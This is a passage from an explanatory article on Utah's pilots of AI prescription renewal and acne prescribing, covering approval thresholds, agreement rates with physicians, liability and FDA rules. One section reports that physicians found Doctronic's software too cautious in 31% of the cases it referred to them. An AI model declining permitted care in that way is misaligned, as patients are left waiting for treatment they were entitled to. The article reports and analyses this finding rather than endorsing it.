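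The first threshold was low, averaging little more than one patient per drug, and Utah has since changed it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move to the second phase, and the office must still approve the move. The state also took two drugs off the list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

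Even if 250 prescriptions in a row were safe, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as about 1.2%. The monthly samples would also be slow to find rare errors. If the software handled 1,000 renewals a month and made one serious mistake each month, a 10% sample would catch one about every ten months and miss the other nine.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. The software declined the other 28% of requests, and physicians thought it was too cautious in 31% of the clinical cases it passed to them.

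The 97% figure is generous because only renewals that the first physician rejected got a second chance at approval. All the reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the software had collected. If the software had failed to ask Mrs Hale about the ibuprofen she buys for her knees, the physician might have agreed with it and been wrong for the same reason. The State of Utah reported in slides for its medical board that an independent evaluation has started. It also reported that physicians agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with one another.

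Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. That would help patients who now wait unnecessarily, but the system would also approve more renewals that a physician should have stopped, unless it also got better at distinguishing them from appropriate ones.

Doctronic's proposal to the state included a study of 500 urgent-care visits by video or phone. Its software gave the same leading diagnosis as the clinician in 81% of them and a matching treatment plan in 99.2%. The higher figure for treatment doesn't necessarily mean the software is better at treatment than at diagnosis, because different minor illnesses often call for the same treatment. Agreement with one clinician also doesn't prove that either was right.

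### The medical board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026. Fierce Healthcare reports that the board had learned of the partnership only after the system was live. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal.

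That resolved the immediate safety concern but left open whether the later phases would be safe, since a patient could then receive a drug before any physician had seen the request. The state has since set up a working group with the board.

Officials reported after about three months that they knew of no serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit through deliberate misuse, and that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Doctronic's initial term ran until October 2026. The state can grant up to two 12-month extensions, each by a separate decision, but its published answers about the programme do not mention one for Doctronic.

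Legion Health's separate pilot covers renewals of some psychiatric medicines. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that clinicians must agree with the software in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and at least 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% agreement would fall well short, unless the two pilots measure agreement differently. If physicians agree with one another only about nine times in ten, a company could struggle to reach 98% even with excellent software. It might have to send every debatable case to a physician, which may be the right design for psychiatric drugs.

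Responsibility for mistakes has also been in dispute. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford found Doctronic's contract unclear about who would be responsible for injuries. Utah officials now say that every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, that companies must have insurance or the means to pay claims themselves, and that patients keep their right to sue. In the later phases, though, the physician whom the patient could hold responsible may have approved only the software's general rules and never seen the individual request.

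### New prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health's pilot allows more independence, because its software diagnoses the patient and chooses the first treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app for adults with acne that uses photographs of the face and their answers to set questions. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. Later, physicians will review only a sample.

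The limits are much tighter than Doctronic's. The software can choose only from treatment plans that physicians approved in advance, all of which use creams or gels. It can't prescribe isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, and it must turn away anyone who is pregnant, breastfeeding or has severe acne. To leave the first stage, a company running this kind of pilot must reach 95% agreement with physicians and never miss one of these exclusions. A severe reaction would return the pilot to full physician review.

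Treating the exclusions separately makes sense. A physician might reasonably prefer one acne cream to another, so disagreement in 5% of cases may do no harm. But giving a single pregnant patient the wrong drug could be disastrous, and a high average agreement rate would hide the error. Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of the software's recommendations, though that figure is the company's own.

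Utah has also approved August AI to renew prescriptions and Expect Fitness to design pelvic floor exercises, but neither pilot had begun by early October. By contrast, Nevada and Illinois forbid AI to provide therapy, according to Reason, and several other states are considering similar laws.

### What federal rules allow

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's software may count as a medical device, which could require permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It is also unclear whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe the creams. In July, the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal law technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan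 to intervene in Utah. The agency could still decide to intervene, which would put the pilots at risk even if their results were good.

The rules are clearer for software that advises clinicians. In 2016 Congress decided that some of this software is not a medical device, so its makers don't need the FDA's permission to sell it. The FDA explains how it interprets that law in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026). According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), to be exempt, software must support a health professional's decision and let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. Warnings about drug interactions and ranked lists of possible diagnoses usually meet these conditions, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulation.

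So the FDA's exemption covers roughly the first two of the four tasks, but not the last two. Software that offers a second opinion or a medication alert can often reach the market without the agency's review. Software that deals directly with a patient and issues a prescription doesn't qualify, because no professional reviews its advice first.

The 2026 guidance also relaxed the FDA's approach to software that gives a single answer. The agency used to treat such software as a device because it left the clinician nothing to choose between. It now intends not to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". The exception might cover a tool that works out Mrs Hale's labelled dose of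 apixaban, but it would be hard to apply to the choice between apixaban, warfarin and no blood thinner, because physicians could defend more than one answer.

The agency also stopped treating support for urgent decisions as a reason to regulate software as a device, the National Law Review reports. That could make it easier to sell a tool for emergency triage, where o1 had its largest lead over physicians. But the exemption requires that physicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and emergency physicians have little time to do so.

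The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let AI qualify as a prescriber. The software would need authorisation from the state and approval, clearance or authorisation from the FDA, so Utah's consent alone would not be enough for Doctronic or Nolla. PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill, introduced in January 2025, as still with a House committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.
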